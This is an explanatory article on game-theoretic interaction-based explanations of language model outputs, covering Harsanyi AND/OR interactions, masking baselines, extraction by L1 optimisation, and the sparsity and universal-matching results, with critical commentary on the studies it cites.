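# Interaction-based explanations of large language model outputs and reasoning

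## What is an interaction-based explanation of a language model's answer?

An interaction-based explanation is an account of why a language model gave a particular answer to a prompt. It takes a number that measures how strongly the model favours the answer and splits it into contributions from single words and from groups of two or more words in the prompt. A group's contribution appears only when its words occur together, so an idiom can affect the number in a way that its words do not individually.

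The method hides parts of the prompt, records how the probability of the answer changes, and does arithmetic on the results, without inspecting the model's layers. The arithmetic comes from game theory, and Quanshi Zhang's research group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University has done most of the work applying it to neural networks.

### The score and the masked prompt

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Can the Inference Logic of Large Language Models be Disentangled*, use the unfinished sentence "he is a green hand in painting means that he is a", where the next word is "beginner". If the model gives "beginner" the probability p, they take as the score the log-odds of that word:

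v(x) = log( p / (1 − p) )

Here x is the prompt. A probability of one half gives a score of 0, 88% gives about 2, and one in ten thousand gives about −9.2. Unlike a probability, the score has no upper or lower limit, and adding a fixed amount to it multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. This makes it more natural to express as a sum. For answers longer than one token, *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2024), a study of legal verdicts, adds up the log-odds of each token given the prompt and the answer's earlier tokens.

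The analyst then cuts the prompt into input phrases. An input phrase can be a token, a word, a phrase or a short sentence, and the analysis keeps or hides it as a whole. Hiding an input phrase is called masking, and it means replacing the phrase with a stand-in meant to carry no information. Shen and colleagues used the padding token, a filler already in the model's vocabulary. Later work replaces the phrase's embedding (the list of numbers that represents it inside the model) with a fixed baseline vector. The answer under study stays the same throughout, so the score still refers to "beginner" even though the model may well prefer another word when "green" is masked.

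A prompt with n input phrases has 2^n masked versions, counting the intact prompt and the one with everything masked, so ten phrases give 1,024. The model's scores on these versions are the only raw data for the explanation, and they depend on the baseline, which is whatever replaces a masked phrase. Every effect in the explanation is therefore relative to a particular way of hiding words. Ren, Li and colleagues (2021) call the choice of the best baseline an open problem in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*.

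### Why importance scores for single words fall short

Attribution, the more familiar way to explain a prediction, gives each word its own share of the model's score. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Sundararajan, Dhamdhere and Agarwal, 2019) describes this as distributing the score for one input over its individual features. These separate shares are not enough because models don't simply add up the effects of individual words. Negation is the standard example, since "bad" counts against a film but "not bad" counts mildly in its favour.

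*High Dimensional Model Explanations* (Patel, Strobel and Zick, 2020) reports a case in which a sentiment classifier correctly labelled a film review as positive. The review ended by saying that the film "is not a bad movie". LIME, a widely used attribution method, assigned strongly negative influence to both "not" and "bad", counting them as evidence against the positive label. Yet the classifier would have labelled the review negative if either word had been missing.

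The idiom "green hand", an example that goes back to *Building Interpretable Interaction Trees for Deep NLP Models* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2020), illustrates the same point. In "he is a green hand", the two words together mean a novice, which has little to do with the colour or the body part. An attribution can give each word a large share, but a reader can't tell from it whether the words mattered separately or only as a pair.

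Context can even reverse the sign of a word's share. In *Explaining Explanations*, Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) examined a sentiment model in which "nonprofessional" had a negative effect on its own, but its positive interactions with the surrounding words were large enough to make its overall attribution positive. Someone who saw only the total would conclude that the model treats "nonprofessional" as praise.

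### The AND interaction

An interaction assigns a number to a set of input phrases. An AND interaction takes effect only when every phrase in its set is present; mask any one of them and the whole effect disappears. The size of the effect comes from a formula known as the Harsanyi dividend:

I(S) = Σ_{T ⊆ S} (−1)^{|S| − |T|} · v(x_T)

S is the set of phrases in question, and T ranges over all its subsets, including the empty set and S itself. The sizes of these sets are |S| and |T|, and x_T is the prompt with everything outside T masked. The formula adds and subtracts the scores of these masked prompts to isolate the part of the score that no smaller group within S accounts for.

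Two words are enough to see it work. Take the answer "beginner" and these invented scores:

| Words left visible | Score | Interaction effect of that set |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | – |
| "green" | 0.2 | 0.2 − 0 = 0.2 |
| "hand" | 0.1 | 0.1 − 0 = 0.1 |
| "green" and "hand" | 2.0 | 2.0 − 0.2 − 0.1 + 0 = 1.7 |

The pair contributes 1.7, and the three effects add up to 2.0, the score with both words visible. An effect of 1.7 multiplies the odds of "beginner" by about 5.5. (Real scores would look different. With the whole prompt masked, a given word out of tens of thousands usually starts far below zero. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, subtract this starting score from all the others before they compute anything, and the effects then explain the distance travelled from it.)

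Larger sets follow the same pattern. For "take it easy", the three-word effect is the score with all three words visible, minus the scores of the three pairs, plus the scores of the three single words, minus the score with nothing visible. If the model recognizes the meaning "calm down" only from the full idiom, the three-word effect accounts for nearly all of the score.

The Shapley value, the best-known attribution rule from game theory, averages what a word adds to the score over all the orders in which the words could be unmasked. *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (Li and Zhang, 2023) restates Harsanyi's result that splitting each AND effect equally among its words gives the Shapley value. In the same example, "green" gets 0.2 + 0.85 = 1.05 and "hand" gets 0.1 + 0.85 = 0.95. A model that ignored the idiom and just added 1.05 for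 "green" and 0.95 for "hand" would have the same Shapley values but different interactions.

The Harsanyi dividend calculates the effect of {green, hand} from prompts in which every other word is masked, so it measures what the pair does alone. If "painting" strengthens the reading of "green hand" as a novice, the formula assigns that extra effect to the three-word set {green, hand, painting}. Patel and colleagues prefer the Banzhaf interaction index, which averages the pair's joint effect over all the contexts in which it could appear, since people rarely meet a phrase with the rest of the sentence blanked out. However, the Banzhaf effects don't necessarily add up to the model's score. In the two-word example they are 1.05, 0.95 and 1.7, which total 3.7, while the score is 2.0. The Harsanyi effects add up exactly to the score for the full prompt and for every masked version of it. Zhang's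 group makes this property, called universal matching, central to its case for the method.

### The OR interaction

An OR interaction describes a set of phrases that can each produce the same effect on their own. Its effect counts in full when at least one phrase in the set is present and disappears only when all of them are masked. Li and Zhang give the example "I think this movie is boring and disappointing", where either adjective is enough to make the review negative and the second adds little.

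A word sometimes adds little to a language model's output when other words already express the same thing. Janizek and colleagues' sentiment model classed "a bad movie" as negative with 0.9981 confidence. Adding three more negative words, to make "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie", raised the confidence only to 0.9984.

AND interactions can represent this too, but clumsily. Suppose the score is 0 with neither word and −2 with "boring", "disappointing" or both. The Harsanyi dividend then assigns −2 to each word and +2 to the pair, which makes the combination appear to count in the film's favour. A single OR interaction with an effect of −2 covers the same four scores without a positive term. The current form of the method therefore uses both kinds, and an optimisation procedure determines how much of the score each kind should explain.

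### Order, salience and cancellation

The order of an interaction is the number of input phrases in its set, so {green} has order 1 and {take, it, easy} has order 3. Researchers in this field use order as their measure of complexity. An interaction's order depends on how the analyst divides the prompt into phrases. If the analyst treats "take it easy" as a single input phrase, the idiom has order 1.

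The effect is a signed number: positive if the interaction pushes the model towards the answer, negative if it pushes the model away. Its absolute value is the interaction's strength. Ten phrases allow more than a thousand AND interactions and about as many OR interactions, so the full list is too long to read in practice. An interaction is salient if its strength exceeds a threshold that the researcher chooses. Ren, Gao and colleagues set it at 5% of the strongest effect for the same input. The method's practical value depends on sparsity, the finding that only a small share of the possible interactions is salient.

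Positive and negative effects can offset each other, which is called cancellation. The natural way to measure it is the uncancelled share:

|sum of effects| / sum of |effects|

In the "green hand" example the share is 1, because all the effects have the same sign. With effects of +3, −2 and +1, the net result is 2 and the strengths add up to 6, so the share is one third and the other two thirds cancel. The legal study reports one minus this share, but it calculates the net AND effect and the net OR effect separately and then adds their absolute values. An AND total of +3 and an OR total of −3 therefore don't count as cancelling, even though together they leave the score unchanged.

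*Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* treats heavy cancellation as a sign of ambiguity in the model's judgment. That may be right in many cases, but a low uncancelled share doesn't establish ambiguity by itself, because some cancellation comes from redundant wording that the chosen kind of interaction fits badly. The two insults above have effects of −2, −2 and +2, and an uncancelled share of one third, when described with AND interactions only. The share is 1 when a single OR interaction is used to describe the same model behaviour.

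### From bargaining games to language models

The dividend is named after the economist John Harsanyi, who used it in a 1963 paper on bargaining in cooperative games. In such a game, players can form coalitions, and a function gives the worth of each possible coalition. A coalition's dividend is the surplus its members create together, beyond what the smaller coalitions within it already create. When the idea is applied to a neural network, the input phrases are the players, the unmasked phrases are the coalition, and the score is the coalition's worth.

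Zhang's group first measured word interactions through Shapley values, in the 2020 work that introduced "green hand", and arranged them in a tree. That work covered BERT, ELMo and several other language networks of the time. Ren, Li and colleagues then used the Harsanyi dividend. In networks trained on a range of tasks, they found that some 10 to 100 combinations were usually enough to approximate the output, and they called these combinations "concepts". But Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts* that no theory ensures that a salient interaction matches a concept in human cognition.

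Shen and colleagues were the first to apply the dividend to a large language model that generates text. It was unclear beforehand whether a much larger network would encode much more complicated combinations of words, or whether its more thorough training would leave it with fewer and cleaner ones. They tested only OPT-1.3b, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters, and used only AND interactions. The model wrote the test sentences, on factual subjects such as physics, medicine and art, and the researchers explained its choice of the next word.

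Their first experiment concerned sparsity. In each sentence shown, a few interactions had large effects and the rest had effects near zero. The researchers then used only the strongest 50, 100, 150 or 200 interactions to reconstruct the model's scores on masked versions of a sentence. The reconstruction generally became more accurate as they used more interactions. Their error measure is a standard deviation over neighbouring masked sentences, so it reflects how much the errors vary but does not detect a constant error that those sentences share.

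The second experiment compared pairs of similar sentences that lead to the same next word, such as two ways of saying that diabetes affects the body's ability to use glucose. The researchers scored the overlap between the two sentences' strongest interactions from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical effects). The average overlap fell steadily from 0.565 for the five strongest interactions to 0.416 for the thirty strongest, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 in each case. Shen and colleagues call this relatively significant transferability. "Moderate" seems more accurate, because the comparison covers only combinations of words that occur in both sentences and so misses some possible differences. They also don't report the overlap for unrelated sentences, which would provide a baseline for judging the 0.565.

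The other two experiments looked at individual sentences, the last two of which ended in errors:

| What the prompt says | Next word | Some of the strongest effects |
|---|---|---|
| The human brain communicates "through electrical and" | chemical | {electrical, and} 4.82; {electrical} 3.46; {through, electrical, and} −2.37 |
| Force, mass and acceleration, "as described by Newton's laws of" | motion | {laws} 5.99; {Newton's} 3.73; {Newton's, laws} 1.10 |
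| The hepatitis B virus "can cause serious" | liver | {serious} 4.54; {hepatitis B} 3.99 |
| An object keeps moving "in a straight" | line | {straight} 9.65; {laws, straight} 0.62 |
| Isaac Newton "was born in the village of" | Newton (wrong) | {Newton} 6.26; {village, of} 1.57; {Physicist} 1.29 |
| Mike's mother has three children, two of them Luis and Drake; the third is | Drake (wrong) | {Drake} 6.94; {name} 1.15; {kids, Drake} 0.64 |

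Shen and colleagues judged most of these interactions to be consistent with human cognition. Many are, such as completing "straight" with "line", where the effect of 9.65 multiplies the odds of that word by about fifteen thousand. But the judgment was informal, and "serious" is an odd leading reason for "liver", ahead of the name of a liver disease. In the brain sentence, some effects partly cancel others. The five strongest add up to 8.10 while their strengths add up to 12.84, an uncancelled share of 0.63.

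The strongest interaction is a single word in every row except the brain sentence. In the last four rows, no combination is even a third as strong as the leading word. "Green hand" is a good example for explaining the method, but it is not typical of what this study found.

The two errors show how far such an explanation can help someone debug a model. In the first, the model placed Newton's birth in a village called Newton (it was Woolsthorpe-by-Colsterworth), and the physicist's name in the prompt had by far the strongest effect in favour of the wrong word. This identifies the source of the mistake within the prompt, but not why the model failed to choose the right name, because the analysis covers only the score of the word it chose. Shen and colleagues suggest that the model may not have been trained on biographies, but this is a guess. They went further with the second error, tracing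 it to the effect of a line break at the start of the prompt on how the model handled the name "Mike". When they removed the line break, an interaction for {Mike} appeared and the model correctly answered "Mike".

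## How are AND and OR interactions extracted from a language model?

The procedure has six steps. The analyst chooses the input phrases, chooses a baseline to replace masked phrases, gets the model's score for every masked version of the prompt, splits each score into an AND part and an OR part, computes the effects, and discards the weak effects. The analyst uses the language model only to produce the scores. The later steps are calculations on those scores, and they can produce more than one explanation of the same answer.

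### Phrases, baseline and scores

Each extra phrase doubles the number of masked versions, so researchers usually analyse about ten phrases at a time. In *Can LLMs Reason Soundly in Law?*, a later version of the legal study, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) shortened each case description and had legal experts pick ten informative phrases from it. In one assault case, these included "chased", "with an axe" and "slightly injured". All the other words stayed visible as a fixed background. The researchers ended the prompt by asking for the specific charge, and scored the charge the model gave.

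Background words influence the result. In Shen and colleagues' sentence about the brain, {electrical} had an effect of 3.46 and {electrical, and} had an effect of 4.82. If "and" were moved into the background, the pair would disappear as a separate interaction and {electrical} would have an effect of 3.46 + 4.82 = 8.28. In general, when the effects are computed directly with the Harsanyi formula, moving a word j into the background changes the effect of a set S from I(S) to I(S) + I(S ∪ {j}). Interactions that depend on background words therefore look simpler than they are, so a low order among ten chosen phrases doesn't show that the model used only a few words of the prompt.

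Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs* (deep neural networks), suggest using the embedding of one of the model's existing special tokens as the baseline vector. But a special token may carry information of its own, and the model's reaction to it would then be mixed into the measured effects of the words. The legal study instead trains the baseline vectors, as the same group did in earlier work on Shapley values, and adjusts them until the extracted interactions are as sparse as possible. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, a study of fine-tuning, use one vector that is supposed to represent a state of no information.

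A baseline must do more than produce sparse effects, because a baseline identical to the original word would make every effect zero, the sparsest possible explanation. In the legal study, Chen and colleagues rule out this case by ensuring that masking all ten phrases substantially changes the verdict. Even so, a vector that gives sparse effects may not be the one that carries the least information.

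Once the phrases and the baseline are set, the analyst runs the model on every masked version, which takes 64 runs for the six tokens of "A stitch in time saves nine".

### Why AND interactions are not enough

Suppose a review calls a film "slow", "dull" and "tedious". The score for the answer "negative" is 0 with all three words masked and 1 whenever at least one of them is visible. The words are interchangeable, and the effects are as follows:

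| Set | AND effect | OR effect |
|---|---|---|
| Each single word (3 sets) | +1 | 0 |
| Each pair (3 sets) | −1 | 0 |
| All three words (1 set) | +1 | +1 |

The AND effects reproduce the scores. With two words visible, for example, they give 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. But this takes seven terms with a combined strength of 7, even though the score never exceeds 1. In general, representing k interchangeable words takes 2^k − 1 AND interactions, or 31 for five words, but only one OR interaction.

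The formula for an OR effect is:

I_or(S) = − Σ_{T ⊆ S} (−1)^{|S| − |T|} · v_or(x_{N∖T})

N is the set of all input phrases, and x_{N∖T} is the prompt with only the phrases in T masked. v_or is the part of the score attributed to OR interactions, which in this example is the whole score. The OR formula removes phrases from the complete prompt, whereas the AND formula adds them to a blank one. For a single phrase, the OR effect is the drop in the score from masking that phrase alone. For a pair, it is the drop from masking both, minus the drops from masking each one separately. In the film review, masking one or two of the words changes nothing, so the single words and pairs have OR effects of zero. Masking all three lowers the score by 1, so the three-word set has an OR effect of 1.

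An OR interaction can also be written as an AND interaction over the absence of words, because "at least one word is present" is the opposite of "all the words are absent". The OR interaction in the example equals a constant of 1 plus an AND interaction of −1 that takes effect when "slow", "dull" and "tedious" are all missing. Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this in the legal study by swapping the roles of the prompt and the baseline. If the baseline is treated as the input and the real words as the masks, the OR effect of a set is its AND effect with the sign reversed.

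Similarly, OR interactions need many terms to represent an AND relationship. A score that rises to 1 only when all three words are present takes one AND term but seven OR terms. Both kinds are used because neither alone can describe everything a model does with few terms.

### Splitting each score

The model provides a single score for each masked version, and that number doesn't reveal how much of it should count as AND and how much as OR. The method therefore introduces an adjustable number, γ_T, for each set T of phrases left visible:

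v_and(x_T) = 0.5 · v(x_T) + γ_T

v_or(x_T) = 0.5 · v(x_T) − γ_T

The two parts always add up to the original score because γ_T cancels. Setting γ_T to zero splits the score evenly, 0.5 · v(x_T) assigns it all to AND, and −0.5 · v(x_T) assigns it all to OR. Ten phrases require 1,024 values of γ_T. The analyst applies the Harsanyi formula to v_and to get the AND effects, and the OR formula to v_or to get the OR effects.

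The resulting effects reproduce all the scores for any choice of γ values, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer one split over another. Chen and colleagues illustrate this in the 2024 paper with a function of five yes-or-no variables. Three AND terms and one OR term describe it exactly, and so do six AND terms.

The method chooses the simpler description by minimising the total strength of the effects:

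minimise over γ: Σ_{S ≠ ∅} ( |I_and(S)| + |I_or(S)| )

This sum of absolute values is called the L1 norm. Counting the non-zero effects would measure simplicity more directly, but that count is hard to minimise. Statisticians often use the L1 norm instead because minimising it tends to push small values to exactly zero. In the film example, the norm is 4 for an even split (3.5 from the AND effects and 0.5 from the OR effects), 7 if everything is assigned to AND, and 1 if everything is assigned to OR. No split can give a norm below 1, because the effects have to add up to 1. The optimisation therefore moves γ from 0 to −0.5 for every version in which at least one of the three words is visible.

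Gradient descent makes these adjustments, changing all the γ values in small steps that lower the total. The language model doesn't need to run again, because the scores stay fixed. Once the values stop changing, the analyst computes the final effects and keeps those whose strength exceeds the threshold.

### One model, several explanations

The L1 objective doesn't reliably produce a single set of interactions. Chen and colleagues tested this in 2024 on two sizes of BERT, an older language model, which they had fine-tuned to classify film reviews. They extracted interactions twice from the same model, with different random starting values for γ, and compared the 100 strongest AND and 100 strongest OR interactions from each run.

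| Model | AND interactions in both runs | OR interactions in both runs |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 10.90% | 16.18% |
| BERT-large | 17.84% | 20.90% |

These figures are very low. The paper's main experiments used at most ten input phrases, and ten phrases give 1,024 possible sets. Two random selections of 100 sets would have about 10% in common, and the AND result for BERT-base is barely better than that. However, the comparison gives equal weight to the strongest and the hundredth-strongest interaction, so agreement could be better among the few strongest, which a reader would look at first.

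The differences must come from splits that tie for the lowest total or from runs that stopped before reaching it. Chen and colleagues attribute them to local minima, meaning separate solutions with similar totals, but that can't be quite right. Every effect is a linear function of the γ values, so the objective is convex and gradient descent can't get stuck in a minimum with a higher total. Some ties are unavoidable because "all present" and "at least one present" mean the same thing for a single word, so its effect can move between the AND list and the OR list without changing the total. But ten words allow only ten ties of this kind, too few to account for most of the disagreement.

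Starting every run from the same γ values would make the results repeatable, but not more correct. The legal study uses this single-model L1 objective and doesn't report how much its interactions vary with the starting values. Its main statistics are totals over many interactions and may vary less than the individual effects, but this would need to be tested separately.

### Looking for interactions that models share

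The remedy in the 2024 paper is to extract interactions from several models at once. Its reasoning is that an interaction found in several models trained for the same task is more likely to reflect the task than the quirks of one model. For m models and the same prompt, the objective becomes:

minimise over γ: Σ_S max_i |I_and^(i)(S)| + Σ_S max_i |I_or^(i)(S)| + α · Σ_i Σ_S ( |I_and^(i)(S)| + |I_or^(i)(S)| )

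Here i indexes the m models. For each set, the first two sums count only the strongest effect across the models. Suppose two models each have one AND effect of strength 3. Together, the effects add 6 to these sums if they belong to different sets, but only 3 if they belong to the same set, so the optimisation favours splits on which the models agree.

With only these two sums, if one model has an effect of 3 for some set, the other models can have effects of up to 3 for that set without increasing either sum. The optimisation can then use those effects to reduce others. The third sum therefore penalises all effects, weighted by α, a number between 0 and 1. Chen and colleagues also keep the splits similar across models by making each γ the sum of a part common to all the models and a part specific to one model, and limiting the size of the specific part.

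The objective ignores signs. An effect of +3 in one model and −3 in the other adds the same amount to the objective as +3 in both, even though the words then affect the two models' outputs in opposite ways. The paper's measure of overlap also ignores signs, but Zhang and colleagues, in their fine-tuning study, count an interaction as shared only if it has the same sign in both models.

The 2024 method also allows for small errors in the scores, which matter most for large sets. Computing an effect of order k involves adding and subtracting 2^k scores. If each score contains independent random noise with variance σ², the noise in the effect has variance 2^k · σ². Its standard deviation is about 1.4σ for a single-word effect and 32σ for an effect of order 10. An apparent interaction among ten phrases could therefore be mostly noise.

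To absorb the noise, Chen and colleagues add a correction ε_T to each masked version:

v(x_T) = v_and(x_T) + v_or(x_T) + ε_T

Each correction can be at most 2% of the difference between the scores for the complete prompt and the fully masked one, so the effects reproduce the scores only to within that margin. Even with this limit, the corrections could in the worst case shift a tenth-order effect by about 20 times that difference, because the effect combines 1,024 scores.

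The experiments covered three pairs of models: the two BERTs on film reviews, LLaMA and OPT-1.3B on next-word prediction, and two image classifiers on handwritten digits. In each case, the joint method found more overlap between the models' strongest interactions than the single-model objective did. The gain was larger for the BERTs than for LLaMA and OPT-1.3B. Low-order interactions were more likely to be shared than high-order ones. The joint method also made the effects slightly less sparse.

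In one of the reviews, the writer complains that the horror film *The Ring* left them "cold and wet". Using ten tokens from this review, the joint method found that 25 of the 50 strongest interactions in each BERT were shared, compared with 16 for the older method. Even 16 out of 50 is a higher rate of overlap than between two runs on the same BERT from different random starts. This is only one sentence and the cut-offs differ, but it suggests that the starting values can matter as much as the choice of model.

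The joint objective rewards overlap, so finding more of it is only weak evidence that the models have more in common than the older method showed. The experiment does show that the scores are compatible with more similar explanations. A more convincing test would extract interactions jointly from two models and then look for them in a third model, analysed separately.

Increasing α from 0 to 1 reduced the overlap and hardly changed the sparsity. The paper presents this as support for the part of the objective that encourages agreement. The result gives less support to the third sum, which was meant to remove redundant effects.

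### Choices left to the analyst

Studies that use the method differ in their settings. One example is Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, who work with multiple-choice questions:

| Study | Input phrases | Threshold | Answer scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 2024 (next-word task) | Ten random words with a clear meaning | 5% of the strongest effect | The model's most probable next word |
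| Chen and colleagues, 2026 (legal study) | Ten phrases chosen by experts | 5% of the strongest effect | The model's charge, in cases it judged correctly |
| Qin and colleagues | The words of the question and its options | 0.1, after rescaling strengths to run from 0 to 1 | The correct option |

The effects explain the score of whichever answer is chosen for analysis. When a model picks option A and the correct option is B, Qin and colleagues explain the score of B. Their effects can show which words counted for or against B, but not why A scored higher. An analyst who wants to know why the model picked A over B has to explain both scores.

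The thresholds are easier to compare. The weakest effects are close to zero, so 0.1 on the rescaled range is roughly 10% of the strongest effect, about twice as strict as the thresholds in the other two studies. Any such cut-off can remove much of the total interaction strength. For one assault case, Chen and colleagues report that the 50 strongest interactions had an average strength of 0.078 and that the rest of the 2,048 averaged 0.005. The combined strength is therefore about 3.9 for the top 50 and about 10 for the rest, so a statistic based on the strengths of the top 50 covers less than a third of the total. Leaving out the weak effects may still barely change the score, because many of them probably cancel.

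Published work has tested only some of these choices. The 2024 paper varies the starting values and α. It also compares its method with using AND interactions alone, which were less sparse and less consistent between the two BERTs. Neither that paper nor the legal study compares the results of different baselines or different selections of phrases. For a ten-phrase prompt, an analyst could check an interaction before relying on it by trying a second baseline, which would take only another 1,024 runs of the model and a new optimisation.

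## What do the mathematical guarantees establish?

Researchers who use interaction-based explanations often call them faithful to the model, citing universal matching and sparsity. Universal matching holds algebraically for any set of scores. Sparsity depends on how the model behaves, so researchers have to measure it.

### Universal matching

For AND interactions, universal matching means that for every set S of visible phrases:

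v(x_S) = Σ_{T ⊆ S} I(T)

The sum includes the empty set, whose term I(∅) is the score with everything masked. To prove the equation, write out each I(T) with the Harsanyi formula and collect the terms that contain the same score v(x_L):

Σ_{T ⊆ S} I(T) = Σ_{L ⊆ S} v(x_L) · Σ_{m=0}^{d} (−1)^m · C(d, m), where d = |S| − |L|

C(d, m) is the number of ways to choose m phrases out of d. The score v(x_L) appears once for every set T that contains L and is contained in S, and each such T consists of L plus m of the d phrases that are in S but not in L. The inner sum is the expansion of (1 − 1)^d, which is 0 unless d is 0, so every score cancels except v(x_S). In the "green hand" example, the score of 0.2 for "green" alone is added in the effect of {green} and subtracted in the effect of the pair.

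Qin and colleagues prove the matching result for OR interactions in a similar way. The OR part of a score equals the sum of the effects of all sets that share at least one phrase with S.

The proof uses no facts about language models, so the equation holds for any scores. Suppose the scores for "green", "hand" and both words together came from die rolls of 5, 2 and 1, and the fully masked prompt scored 0. The effects would be 5, 2 and 1 − 5 − 2 = −6, which add up to 1, the score for both words together. With ten phrases, there are 1,024 scores and 1,024 terms to reproduce them, much as a polynomial with enough coefficients can pass through any set of points. Since the match would be just as exact for a broken model, it is no evidence about the model.

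The AND effects are also the only numbers that satisfy the equation, a result that Ren and colleagues trace to earlier work in game theory. The scores and the effects contain the same information, because each set can be computed from the other.

Adding OR interactions removes this uniqueness. With ten phrases, there are 2,046 non-empty interactions to fit only 1,023 differences from the fully masked score. An analyst could pick all the OR effects at random, subtract their contributions from the scores, and still find AND effects that fit the remainder exactly.

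The L1 objective used to choose among these decompositions also produces some zeros by itself. By a standard result in linear programming, a problem of this form always has a solution with no more non-zero terms than scores to reproduce, so at least half of the 2,046 effects can be zero whatever the scores are. Sparsity is evidence about the model only to the extent that it goes well beyond this level.

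### The sparsity theorem

Ren and colleagues prove that AND interactions are sparse under three conditions on the average gain ū(m). This gain is the average score over all versions with m phrases visible, minus the score with everything masked.

| Condition | In plain words |
|---|---|
| I(S) = 0 whenever S has more than M phrases, with M < n | Very large combinations have no effect of their own |
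| ū(m′) ≤ ū(m) whenever m′ ≤ m | On average, showing more of the prompt never lowers the score |
| ū(m′) ≥ (m′/m)^p · ū(m) whenever m′ ≤ m | On average, masking phrases doesn't make the score collapse |

The number p measures how quickly the score falls. If p is 1, half of the phrases keep at least half of the gain. If p is 2, half of the phrases keep at least a quarter. When every average gain is positive, some value of p always satisfies the third condition, so the condition matters only if p is small.

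These averages depend on how many phrases interact, because random masking is less likely to leave a larger set intact. If an analyst leaves five of ten phrases visible at random, any given pair stays fully visible with a probability of 10/45, or 22%, and any given set of five with a probability of 1/252, or 0.4%. If sets of five produced the whole score, masking half the prompt would remove nearly all of the score on average, and p would have to be at least 8. A small p therefore limits how much the larger combinations can contribute in total.

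To get from a total to a count, Ren and colleagues divide by the threshold τ above which an effect is salient. If the effects of order k have a total strength of 10, at most 20 of them can have a strength of 0.5 or more. The bound on the number of salient interactions of order k is:

R(k) ≤ |A(k)| / (τ · |η(k)|)

A(k) is the signed sum of all effects of order k, and η(k) is the share of those effects that does not cancel. The theorem shows that A(k) grows roughly like n^p, apart from a correction to the exponent. In the legal study, Chen and colleagues summarise this as the number of salient interactions being on the order of n^p, with p usually between 1.5 and 2.0. For ten phrases, n^p is then between 32 and 100, but this is a growth rate and does not predict the count, which also depends on the threshold and on cancellation.

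Cancellation is the weak point because none of the three conditions limits it. Many strong positive and negative effects can offset each other and leave A(k) small. Ren and colleagues treat this as a separate case and argue that the count remains far below the number of possible sets unless η(k) is exponentially small. The legal study found that more than 60% of the interaction effects cancelled. If the uncancelled share within an order were 40%, the bound would be two and a half times as high as without cancellation.

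Comparing the bound with actual counts also doesn't test the theorem. By definition, |A(k)| divided by |η(k)| is the total strength of the effects of order k. With exact values inserted, the bound is therefore the total strength divided by the threshold, and the number of effects above the threshold can't exceed this, whatever their values. Ren and colleagues make the comparison in three language models and find average bounds of 184 to 293 against average counts of 29 to 51, which shows that the bound is loose.

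Ren and colleagues also describe cases in which interactions aren't sparse. One is a network that recognises sky when any of many patches is blue, because expressing an OR relationship takes many AND terms. Another is a network whose task depends on every input. They trained a small network to detect whether a string of ten binary digits contains an odd number of 1s, and it classified all 1,000 training examples correctly. The value of p was between 9.9 and 19.7, so the theorem gives no useful limit for such a network.

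The theorem covers only AND interactions. Qin and colleagues extend it to OR interactions by applying it to the AND and OR parts of the score, swapping the roles of masked and visible phrases for the OR part. This requires each part to meet the three conditions. Ren and colleagues checked the conditions on the model's whole score, but the L1 objective can split that score into parts that don't meet them.

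### Do language models meet the conditions?

Ren and colleagues tested OPT-1.3B, LLaMA-7B and Aquila-7B on the first 1,000 sentences of SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset built from Wikipedia. Each test sentence opened a paragraph and was at least 30 words long, and the model had to predict the next word. The researchers masked ten meaningful words in different combinations and left the other words as background. They counted an AND interaction as salient if its strength exceeded 5% of the strongest effect.

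| Model | Sentences that meet the second condition | Average salient interactions in those sentences | Average in the other sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 89.87% | 29 | 43 |
| LLaMA-7B | 84.52% | 51 | 80 |
| Aquila-7B | 87.46% | 30 | 66 |

The average value of p was about 0.9 to 1.5, somewhat below the range in the legal study. High-order interactions were close to zero. For the comparison with the bound, the researchers set M to 9, so the first condition is weak here and rules out only the interaction among all ten words.

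These results support the conditions for most of the sentences tested. However, the researchers had already discarded sentences for which the model predicted a word like "the" or "a", and sentences in which unmasking all ten words raised the score by less than 1, 2 or 3, depending on the model. The average score probably doesn't rise steadily in sentences where the ten words barely raise it, so the percentages would likely be lower without this selection.

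In either case, only 3% to 8% of the 1,024 possible sets have effects above the threshold. By a rough calculation, independent random scores would leave about two thirds of the effects above it, so the models' scores are clearly far from random. The effects are also sparse in the sentences that fail the second condition, which suggests that the theorem doesn't identify everything that produces sparsity.

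Two details make the counts less impressive. They vary widely between sentences, with a standard deviation of 52 around the mean of 29 for OPT-1.3B, so some sentences have far more salient interactions than average. The researchers also adjusted the scores before counting, choosing the adjustments that made the effects smallest in total, which pushed the results towards sparsity. Each score could move by up to 4% of the difference between the scores for the complete and the fully masked prompt.

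Ren and colleagues interpret sparsity as the emergence of "symbolic" patterns in the network. They attribute it to the task rather than to the network's architecture or parameters, arguing that a model that has to respond smoothly to partly hidden inputs will usually have sparse interactions. Their explanation of where sparsity comes from is easier to accept than their symbolic interpretation, because sparsity shows only that the scores have a simple structure, which may not be an intelligent one. For example, a model that gave each word a weight and added up the weights would have only ten non-zero effects for ten words, and few people would call that symbolic reasoning.

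### How well do the strongest interactions reproduce the scores?

A short explanation is useful only if it still matches the model's scores after the weak interactions are removed. Qin and colleagues tested this on several language models with multiple-choice questions, keeping only the strongest 3% or 5% of the AND and OR interactions. They plotted the reconstructed scores against the actual scores for every masked version of a question and describe the error as minimal. Chen and colleagues also report successful tests of matching and sparsity in the legal study.

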